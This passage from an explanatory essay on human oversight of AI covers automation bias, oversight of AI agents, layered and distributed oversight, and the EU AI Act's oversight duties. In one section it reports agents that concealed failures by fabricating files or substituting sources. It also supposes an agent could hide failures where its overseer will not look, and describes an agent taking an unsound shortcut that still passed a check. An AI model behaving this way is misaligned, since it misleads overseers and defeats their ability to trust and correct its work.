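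Mitchell and colleagues connect this pattern with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine decisions encourage fast reasoning, and people don't switch easily to slow reasoning in the middle of a task. So when the loan officer is told to "check carefully", she has to reason slowly in a job that mostly encourages fast reasoning.

People who watch for a rare event become worse at noticing it, even if the machine recommends nothing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on earlier laboratory work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Reliable machines make this worse. If a tool makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, she will encounter a mistake about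 once every two working weeks. She gets little practice at recognising mistakes, and on most days she could skim every case without consequence.

Bainbridge, writing about industrial process control, argued that automating most of a job makes the remaining human part harder and leaves people less able to do it. Engineers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators then rarely do the routine work, so their skill at it declines. They also stop following the state of the plant closely, because they no longer need to know it in order to act. When something happens that the automation can't handle, they have to take over at short notice, in unusual conditions, and the job demands more skill than it did before.

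Better automation can still reduce errors overall, even if it makes the reviewer less attentive. Suppose one tool gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and an alert reviewer catches 70 per cent of those errors, so that 3 per cent of cases end up wrong. A better tool gets only 1 per cent wrong, but its bored reviewer catches just 20 per cent of the errors, leaving 0.8 per cent. The second arrangement is safer, but its reviewer corrects only one case in every five hundred, compared with seven in every hundred for the first. An organisation that relies on the second reviewer as its main protection against a rare and serious failure has much less protection than it thinks.

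### Supervising work that takes many steps

The professionals in the hiring experiment judged one recommendation at a time. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have to judge dozens of steps as well as the result, because the agent takes a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out by running code, editing files or using websites. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They studied it in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

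Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. *Knowledge* is understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* is being able to see and interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps. *Control* is being able to direct it, for example by limiting which files it can open. *Intervention* is stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect or undo its work. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the agent products that Passi and Singh observed, developers had mostly provided for intervention and sometimes for control, and had paid less attention to knowledge and observation, perhaps because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

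These components largely overlap with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, epistemic access and causal power. They have little to do with whether the overseer is alert or wants to do the job well, so a tired user could still approve everything in a product that provides all four components.

Passi and Singh also describe three practices: *steering*, in which the user sets the agent's permissions and gives it instructions; *real-time monitoring*; and *post-hoc auditing*, in which someone reconstructs how the agent produced its output. These correspond roughly to Baum and Laux's anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous oversight.

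One of the laboratory's tests shows why a reviewer has to examine more than the output. The researchers filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, then asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved in the two conditions. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed in each condition and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the test's tolerance, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, the one with the most labelled data. The figures were within tolerance because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

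An automatic check of the answer would have passed this work, and nobody would have been misled about these flies. But on another dataset, the same shortcut could produce a wrong answer that looks just as tidy. The method also discards the variation between flies, which scientists need to judge whether a difference is meaningful. The team caught the problem because testing agents was their job and they had time to retrace the work. A biologist who only wanted the result would have had less reason to check.

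The laboratory's lead researcher on the project described another kind of error that is harder to spot. The agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. He quickly checks such an analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs and the lines on the plot still alternate, but the labels describe the wrong moments. Passi and Singh present this as a recurring type of error rather than a particular incident. It shows that a quick check can catch large faults and miss small ones.

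A more thorough audit quickly becomes a large task in itself. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain what it did doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

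Steering avoids some of this work but adds more at the start, when the user has to write the instructions. The biology team argued over how much to tell the agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. Outside a test, it is fine for the user to supply part of the solution, but a user who has to specify every step is still doing much of the work.

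Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and all 17 used AI agents at least weekly for their jobs. They set limits and standing instructions in advance, drafted plans with the agent, and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. One reason may be that they had broken their projects into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly. Those who did step in midway found it hard to get an agent back on track, and one said he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

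Reviewing the finished code was also difficult because the developers had not written it. One of them spent quite a while working out where to make a change as small as a font size. If a developer asked the agent to fix something, she had to review the code again in case the agent had changed anything else.

To cope, the developers took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Each shortcut saves a lot of time but has an obvious weakness. The fruit fly agent, for example, departed from the expected plan and still passed its test. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying shortcut, because developers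 are least able to notice mistakes there and also check the least.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for prototypes that nobody will rely on, and several developers said they relaxed their scrutiny in such cases. The interviews record what developers said about their work, so they do not show how many errors got through. The developers were experienced, well resourced and mostly from one firm, so other users may well find supervision harder.

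### Does the job wear people down?

Bainbridge thought that operators would lose skills they no longer used. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and the user stops reading the requests closely. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems. The user also loses track of what the agent is doing, which makes it harder to step in. The user then steps in less often and gets even less practice.

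Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this decline could spread from the user to the system. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect might even confine its failures to those parts. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

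The evidence for this argument is stronger for some parts than for others. Research on automation supports the claim that people lose skill and awareness when a machine takes over their work. For AI in particular, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of overreliance, developers' own accounts and some early findings, such as a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during essay writing does not show how many errors people would miss when supervising AI. The feedback loop through training is still only a possibility, which is how Mitchell and colleagues present it. Passi co-wrote this paper, the laboratory report and the interview study, so their agreement does not amount to three independent results.

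Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. This shows that the new task is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The developers in the interviews had already learned to give agents smaller tasks, which can improve oversight, but they had also learned to skim, which can weaken it.

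Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would also test their claim. A deployer can plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the overseer catches. If her detection rate falls over a shift, she needs a break. If it falls over months, she may need retraining or regular practice at doing the task unaided. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to discipline staff. An overseer who expects planted errors might also learn to spot those rather than real mistakes.

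### Where human review helps

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the machine lacks. That fits the finding by Vaccaro and her co-authors that combinations of people and AI did well where people alone outperformed the AI. It also fits the hiring professionals' belief that they added most by judging an applicant's particular situation. Their employers could test that belief by having them record the reason for each override and checking how those cases turned out.

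Changes to the tool can also help. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the preference by gender disappeared when professionals had the fair model, even though they followed it only loosely. Gender had been removed from the model beforehand, so the professionals did not have to detect any bias themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other studies in which interface changes improved people's use of AI. In one, people made better decisions when the system explained what would have changed the result, and in another, they relied less on wrong answers when the system expressed uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues mention a remedy that directly addresses anchoring, which is to withhold the machine's answer until the reviewer has formed her own view. However, early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on them.

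How an employer organises the job also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) ran workshops in which people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

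*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and felt cut off from the students and from one another. A filter that let them choose which conversations to examine made the job more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their comments made any difference, and for most of the study they were right. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their feedback before letting it change the assistant, and used it to update the model only once. Both studies recorded how people experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught, so they show how to keep reviewers engaged but not how much this improves safety.

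Reviewers may also stay more engaged when they have to answer for the result. One developer in the interviews said he read and approved every line of an agent's code on serious projects because colleagues would later make decisions in meetings that relied on his knowing exactly how it worked. He had the expertise and could expect questions about the code, while few people who click through a queue of recommendations can expect to be questioned about them.

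The roles that Crootof and colleagues call justificatory and dignitary have little to do with error rates. A person refused a bank loan may want to explain an unusual circumstance to somebody who can take it into account, and to hear the reasons from someone who accepts responsibility for them. Greater accuracy does not address these concerns, so experiments on accuracy cannot refute them. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. These definitions are based mainly on results, so they give little weight to the justificatory and dignitary roles.

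A reviewer in name only does not satisfy these concerns either. Someone with 15 seconds for each case cannot listen to an applicant, and someone who sees herself as the employer's representative may not want to. If a bank keeps a human reviewer for the sake of dignity or legitimacy, it should probably let applicants reach her and give her the time to hear them and the authority to change the decision.

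## What does it mean to say that oversight is distributed?

Oversight of an AI system is *distributed* when several people or organisations divide the work of monitoring the system and intervening, often at different stages of its life. A single reviewer misses many errors, so an obvious remedy is to involve more people. Passi and Singh, for example, conclude that those who build AI agents and those who deploy them have to share oversight. However, people who call oversight distributed may be making any of four claims.

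*Division of labour* means that each overseer does the part of the job they are competent to do. Gaube and colleagues make this claim by including the word "distributed" in their definition of oversight. In their example, an operator monitors single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors the communication between operators and developers.

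*Backup* means that several overseers can catch the same fault, so one overseer's lapse need not cause harm. Engineers who design hazardous plants call this "defence in depth". In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes the strategy and explains why he expects it to weaken over time.

*Mutual checking* means some overseers watch other overseers rather than the AI system. Laux defends it as institutionalised distrust, a set of rules designed on the assumption that overseers may fail.

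*Collective control* means that authority over a system belongs to an institution or to the public rather than to any individual. Ben Green's "institutional oversight" (2022) is one such proposal, and others have since suggested giving the public a larger role.

A hospital can have any of these without the others. If two radiologists read every head scan, they back each other up. If one reads heads and the other reads chests, they divide the labour, and neither will catch the other's mistakes. A senior colleague who rereads a sample of their reports is checking them. If a public body must approve an AI tool before they can use it, control is partly collective, even if nobody from that body looks at a scan.

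### Three layers around the CT tool

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. For the hospital tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans, they describe the layers roughly as follows.

| Layer | What overseers watch, and when | Who decides, and how | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The tool's flags, highlighted regions and confidence scores, on every scan | The radiologist, mostly at her own discretion | She trusts the tool too much, tires of false alarms or is unsure when to intervene |
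| Systemic | Alert rates, overrides, IT tickets, processing times and incident reports, every week or month and after an incident or update | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, under set governance procedures | Logs are incomplete, averages hide serious errors, or staff get used to a fault |
| Compliance | Audit findings, notices of harm and patients' legal claims, at periodic audits and after serious incidents | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies, under formal legal rules | Reports arrive late, or the criteria are too general to capture a clinical problem |

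People in each layer go through the same control loop, but with different evidence and at different speeds. Suppose some scans stop reaching the server that runs the tool after a software update. The radiologist sees a scan without a flag, just as she would if the tool had found no bleeding. If she then finds a bleed herself, it looks like an ordinary miss by the tool. The safety team can see that the tool is processing fewer scans and that IT tickets have increased, so it is more likely to identify the cause. Once the hospital reports the incident, the regulator can ask whether other hospitals installed the same update.

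The layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. The radiologist, who both uses and oversees the tool, can alert the systemic layer to a risk that she cannot deal with herself. The layers also do not correspond to organisations, since the systemic layer includes both hospital staff and the maker's engineers, so an organisation that claims to have all three layers has not yet specified who does what. The definition of the compliance layer is a little unclear, because Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring "in real-time", but in their CT example it depends on periodic audits and incident notices. The example seems the better guide, because a regulator cannot follow every scan.

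These layers mostly divide the work and only partly back each other up. If a patient has a bleed tonight, only the radiologist is likely to act in time. The systemic and compliance overseers mainly protect later patients.

Gaube and colleagues also applied their template to hiring, where an AI system scores recorded job interviews. The system transcribes what applicants say and makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager looks for such problems in individual cases, a technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether the problems that the others report are unfair. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The compliance officers may then never hear of it.

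### Rasmussen's chain of control

The idea of layers comes from research on industrial accidents. Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where his group began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally legislators.

Rasmussen arranges these people in levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, and its staff, with the hazardous process at the bottom. Legislators set priorities, regulators turn them into rules for particular kinds of workplace, companies interpret the rules for their own equipment, managers make plans, and staff carry them out. Logs, operations reviews, incident reports and safety reviews carry information back up. Rasmussen treats the arrangement as a control loop and warns that "no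 control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In the CT example, a regulator who receives only the hospital's incident reports can respond only to what the hospital has noticed and reported.

Rasmussen also observed that the levels change at different speeds, with technology changing much faster than management structures and the law changing slowest. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, so legislators increasingly set a goal and left the details to people who knew the workplace. This division of labour is sensible, but it can weaken mutual checking. Rasmussen expected separate safety departments to merge with ordinary management, which would treat safety as one criterion among several. By contrast, in Gaube and colleagues' example of air traffic control, compliance staff remain clearly separate from operations.

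Many people can share control over a process without any of them seeing the whole of it. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and Rasmussen found that decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and the operation of the ship had all contributed. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. It had moved to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and the crew worked under time pressure. Distributed control was part of the problem, because people in different departments were each trying to save money and could not see in their daily work how their decisions combined.

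### Before, during and after use

Overseers also differ in when they can act. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2021) developed a framework for autonomous weapons that divides control into three levels and three periods. The technical level covers the machine, the socio-technical level the people working with it, and the governance level the institutions that supervise them.

| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
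|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A hospital board approves the tool and assigns responsibilities | A safety board receives current data and can suspend the tool | A review panel questions those involved in a missed bleed |
| Socio-technical | Staff learn the tool's limits and agree how to use it | The radiologist monitors the output and can override it | She explains how she and the tool reached the result |
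| Technical | Engineers specify the tool's goal and inputs | Automatic checks compare its performance with that goal | Logs allow staff to reconstruct what it did |

Verdiesen and her co-authors found nothing in the literature on weapons that described governance during use. Institutions set rules beforehand and reviewed events afterwards, but no independent body monitored a weapon while soldiers were using it. A later inquiry would therefore struggle to confirm whether people had done what they said they had. A hospital could fill the same gap with the safety board in the table, provided that the board's data did not come only from the staff it was supervising.

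Manheim and Homewood draw on this framework to distinguish control from oversight. They criticise Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) for keeping the three periods but neglecting the three levels. Timing alone doesn't distinguish a radiologist who can override one result from a board that can suspend the tool, because both act during use. Yet they have very different powers and need very different information.

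### Can a designer be the person in control?

The literature on weapons also produced the idea of *meaningful human control*. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The main philosophical account of the idea does not require a soldier with a finger on the trigger, although the phrase suggests one.

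Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published that account in 2018. They based it on "guidance control", a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase does not meet this standard, because no reason to leave the vase alone would have changed what he did.

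Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for an autonomous system. The *tracking* condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

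The CT tool tracks the right reasons if it moves a scan up the list because the patient may be bleeding, but not if the order depends on the make of the scanner. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, an engineer at the company that built it understands how it ranks scans and accepts her share of responsibility for patients who wait longer because of it. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching the tool, so the person in control may be a designer who finished her work long before the scan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) added that several people can have such control over one system, and that even a company or a state can have it.

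This account explains how people can remain responsible for a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene, but it is less useful for deciding who will step in when something goes wrong. The engineer does not know about tonight's scan, so she lacks the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The tool could meet both conditions and still miss a bleed that nobody is in a position to catch. Meaningful human control in this sense therefore cannot replace real-time oversight where a person could still prevent the harm.

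Liu and Xu place control at the moment of decision. They would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require human supervision when it makes moderately risky proposals, and leave the final decision to a human in high-risk work such as robotic surgery. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and describe it as more a philosophy of control than a theory that can be put directly into practice.

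### Institutions and the public

Green doubts that assigning a person to watch an algorithm does much good, and Gaube and colleagues cite him when warning that overseers can create an illusion of control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human checks work. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if this case then passed democratic review by the public.

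Green's proposal reverses the usual order, in which an agency buys a system and then adds a reviewer to make it acceptable. Michigan's unemployment agency would have struggled to defend its system in public if a trial had shown beforehand how many of its fraud accusations were wrong even after human review. But advance approval cannot catch faults that appear later, and reviewers who do well in a trial may do worse after a year on the job. The proposal therefore also needs monitoring during use and a way to reopen the approval decision.

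In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that experts, standards bodies and professional campaigners settle political questions about AI among themselves. He distinguishes two forms of democratic control. The "weak" form covers only governments' own use of AI, and requires a government to disclose its systems, use them under laws that voters can influence, and submit to an authority independent of the executive. The "strong" form covers all AI and lets the public decide, for example through citizens' assemblies, whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection.

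Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in part that holding individuals accountable may come too late or miss the cause. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but the deskilling and automation of social work remained. A system can also do harm in aggregate when no single decision is clearly at fault. Still, he does not want the public to guide every technical choice. He accepts that democratic decisions take considerable resources and that citizens can't make them about thousands of minor algorithms. He also warns that experts could capture an assembly unless its members can hear from competing experts.

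Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, spread oversight more widely still. They describe it as a "distributed social capacity" that people throughout society should have, rather than control concentrated in institutions. They point out that most people encounter AI through social media feeds and recommendations, not in jobs that involve overseeing it. Under their proposal, schools, professional training and adult education would teach people to question a system's output, notice when it exceeds reasonable limits, and examine their own demands on it. Xie and Cullen believe this would adapt better to new technology, and cost less, than constantly revising rules and audits, but they offer no cost comparison and leave empirical testing of their framework to later work.

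A capacity of this kind is not yet oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it, because nobody has assigned the task. It also gives people little causal power. A user who realises that a feed is manipulating her can close the app, but she cannot change what it shows to others. Even a well-educated patient cannot see how often the CT tool misses a bleed. Education more plausibly supports other kinds of oversight. Xie and Cullen themselves say that public deliberation and published information about models are useful only if people can think critically about them.

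### How much does another layer add?

How much backup helps depends on whether overseers miss the same faults. Suppose that three layers of oversight each catch 70 per cent of faults. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer does not change the chance that the others will miss the same fault, then 2.7 per cent of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of faults are invisible to all three layers. Each layer still catches 70 of every 100 faults, so it must catch 70 of the 80 visible ones, or 87.5 per cent. If the layers' failures on visible faults are independent, about 0.2 per cent of those faults get past all three. All the invisible faults also get past, so the three layers miss about 20.2 per cent of all faults. The next table extends this invented example to other numbers of layers.

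| Number of layers | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed if 20% of faults are invisible to every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

Someone who tests each layer separately will measure a catch rate of 70 per cent in both situations, so they cannot tell which one the organisation is in. With the shared blind spot, a third or fourth layer of the same kind adds almost nothing, and a much weaker layer would help more if it caught different faults. Suppose the third layer catches only 30 per cent of faults, but is just as likely to catch those that the first two cannot. The share missed then falls from 21.3 to about 15 per cent.

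The three layers around the CT tool could easily miss the same error, because they all depend on the radiologist noticing it. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured by the lack of a flag, misses it too, she will not override the tool or file a report. The safety team then has no correction to count, and the regulator receives no notice. To find such cases, the hospital could ask someone to reread a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the tool's output, or check whether patients it sent home later returned with a bleed. Patients' legal claims also reach the compliance layer without going through the radiologist, but usually long after the harm.

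Separate organisations are not necessarily independent either, because the same pressure can affect them all. Rasmussen describes how this happened in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s. Competition stopped insurers and national authorities from restraining shipowners as they were supposed to. The owners also influenced the classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, and neither the owners nor the societies kept legislators adequately informed.

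### Do people relax when others are also watching?

Extra layers may also make the people in each one less careful. Rasmussen explains that under defence in depth, someone who cuts a corner usually sees no bad result, because another defence still holds. Managers want to save money and staff want to save effort, so everyone's practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe. How far one person can safely go depends on which corners the others have cut, which she often cannot see. Rasmussen attributes the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to this drift rather than to a coincidence of independent failures.

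With the CT tool, the radiologist might skim unflagged scans because she knows that a safety team reviews the tool. The safety team might rely on the regulator's approval, and the regulator might have approved the tool because it assumed that a radiologist would read every scan carefully. Each would be relying on work that the others were no longer doing properly.

In the invented example, suppose this causes every layer's catch rate to fall from 70 to 40 per cent. If their failures are independent, three layers miss 21.6 per cent of faults, which is still better than the 30 per cent that one alert layer would miss. With the shared blind spot, however, they miss 30 per cent, the same as one alert layer, even though the organisation is paying for three. It is harder to say how far people relax in practice. Rasmussen relies heavily on accident inquiries, which examine cases where the defences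 failed and so cannot show how often they hold.

Rasmussen recommends making the limits of safe operation visible and giving people a chance to learn how to work near them, though he does not conclude that organisations should give up on multiple defences. He has less faith in simply widening the safety margin, because people adapt to it, as drivers may when their cars have better brakes. Safety campaigns can counteract the drift, but only while someone keeps up the pressure.

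For the CT tool, making the limits visible could mean regularly showing the radiologist which bleeds she and the tool missed, including those a colleague caught in time. The hospital should also give each overseer a task that nobody else will do for them, as Gaube and colleagues' hiring example suggests. It could extend Mitchell and colleagues' idea of planting known errors from one reviewer to the whole chain, by sending test scans with known bleeds through the normal process and recording which layer, if any, caught each one. If every layer kept missing the same kinds of bleed, the hospital would know that its layers shared a blind spot and which cases a new check had to cover.

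## How is the work divided between designers and deployers?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most complete written division of oversight between the companies that design AI systems and the organisations that use them. Designers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must provide people to do so. Each duty is of little use without the other, because a clear warning doesn't help if nobody has time to read it, and even well-trained overseers can do little if the system gives them no information.

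High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The second is tied to the EU product laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices. An AI system belongs to this group if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The hospital's CT tool would most likely belong to the second group.

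### What the Act asks of each side

Article 14, *Human Oversight*, requires the designer to build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the designer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. The designer can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

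Article 14 also lists what the designer must enable an overseer to do. The left column below paraphrases that list, and the other two show how the CT tool's maker and the hospital might each contribute.

| The overseer must be able to | The maker could supply | The hospital could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Test results for blurred scans and for different scanners | Training that uses its own scanners and patients |
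| Remain aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the result until she has read the images | Enough time to read unflagged scans properly |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what the probability score means | Practice on past cases |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that restores the worklist's original order | A rule that she may use it without asking anyone |
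| Interrupt the tool safely | An off switch that leaves the worklist working | Somebody on every shift with authority to use it |

Most of this list concerns two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, epistemic access and causal power. It leaves out a third, fitting intentions. The item on automation bias comes closest to the fourth, self-control, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a plain warning about the biased model did not stop its advice from changing whom the professionals chose.

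Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers in only one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

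Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), sets out the deployer's main duties. A deployer must follow the designer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) that the deployer must also monitor the system, inform others of risks and suspend use when necessary. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

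Authority and support matter most here, because a hospital could satisfy the other two requirements, competence and training, with a certificate from a training course. Authority means that the radiologist can overrule the tool without having to persuade anyone first. Support could include time, but the Act sets no maximum caseload. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the designer's measures. The designer can ask for a second reader, but the hospital decides who that is and what other work they have during the shift.

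The Act also imposes a general AI literacy duty on every designer and deployer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter rule in Article 26 remains, so a hospital that assigns an untrained person to oversee a high-risk system cannot defend that choice by pointing to a general course it offered her.

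Deployers also check designers in a few places. Under Article 26, for example, a public authority that finds a system missing from the EU database must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This is a narrow form of the mutual checking described earlier, since the authority only has to look up an entry.

### From the instructions to the radiologist's screen

The two sets of duties meet when a designer knows about a weakness that an overseer must handle. Suppose the maker's tests show that the CT tool finds 95 of every 100 bleeds on sharp images but only 75 when the patient has moved. Article 14 requires the maker to enable the radiologist to understand this limit, and the maker can do so in two ways.

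The maker could leave the problem to the hospital by writing in the instructions that staff should read blurred scans promptly, whatever the tool shows. Someone at the hospital would then have to notice the instruction, turn it into a local protocol and teach it to the night staff, and the radiologist would have to remember it during her shift. Even then she may be unable to comply, because the worklist shows names and times, and she cannot tell that a scan is blurred until she opens it.

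Alternatively, the maker could have the tool detect blur and display "not analysed". This would work on every scan without relying on anyone's memory. But the message has to reach the worklist, which often runs on another company's software. If that software can display only "flagged" or "not flagged", the warning disappears and the blurred scan looks like a negative one. The maker may never notice, because the message appears correctly in its own viewer.

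The hospital can find this fault before the first patient arrives by sending a blurred test scan through the installed system and checking that the warning appears on the radiologist's screen. If it doesn't, the hospital should tell the maker and can keep the tool away from such scans until someone fixes the display. Article 26 gives the hospital reason to do this, but a hospital that checks only whether it has followed the instructions would probably not think of it.

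Building a measure into the system is usually safer when the designer knows about the problem in advance and the system can detect it. Leaving the measure to the deployer makes more sense when it depends on local facts, such as who is on duty or how far away the neurosurgeons are. Article 14 leaves this choice largely to the designer, who may be tempted to write a warning because it costs less than changing the product.

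### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, so the maker of the CT tool and the hospital have until the later date. EU legislators said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The delay means there is no record of enforcement from which to judge how well the division works.

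Systems already on the market get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a maker sells the first unit of its tool before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change the design, the high-risk duties won't apply to that model, even to units sold later. The exemption also covers deployers, so a hospital using an old tool next to a new one could be required by the Act to assign a trained overseer only to the new one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For other systems, the exemption might discourage makers from thoroughly redesigning a weak model, since the high-risk duties would then apply to it.

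The Omnibus could also put the designer's and the deployer's duties under different laws. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act. It can then limit certain duties for those products, including the designer's duties in Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The CT tool's maker might then follow medical device law on some aspects of oversight, while the hospital's duties under the Act stayed the same. For machinery, such as a factory robot, the Commission must carry the Act's design requirements over into the separate law on machines, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. If it leaves Article 26 out, an employer's duty to supervise the robot would have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

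### The missing standard

Article 14 is general, so designers are waiting for a technical standard to make it concrete. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

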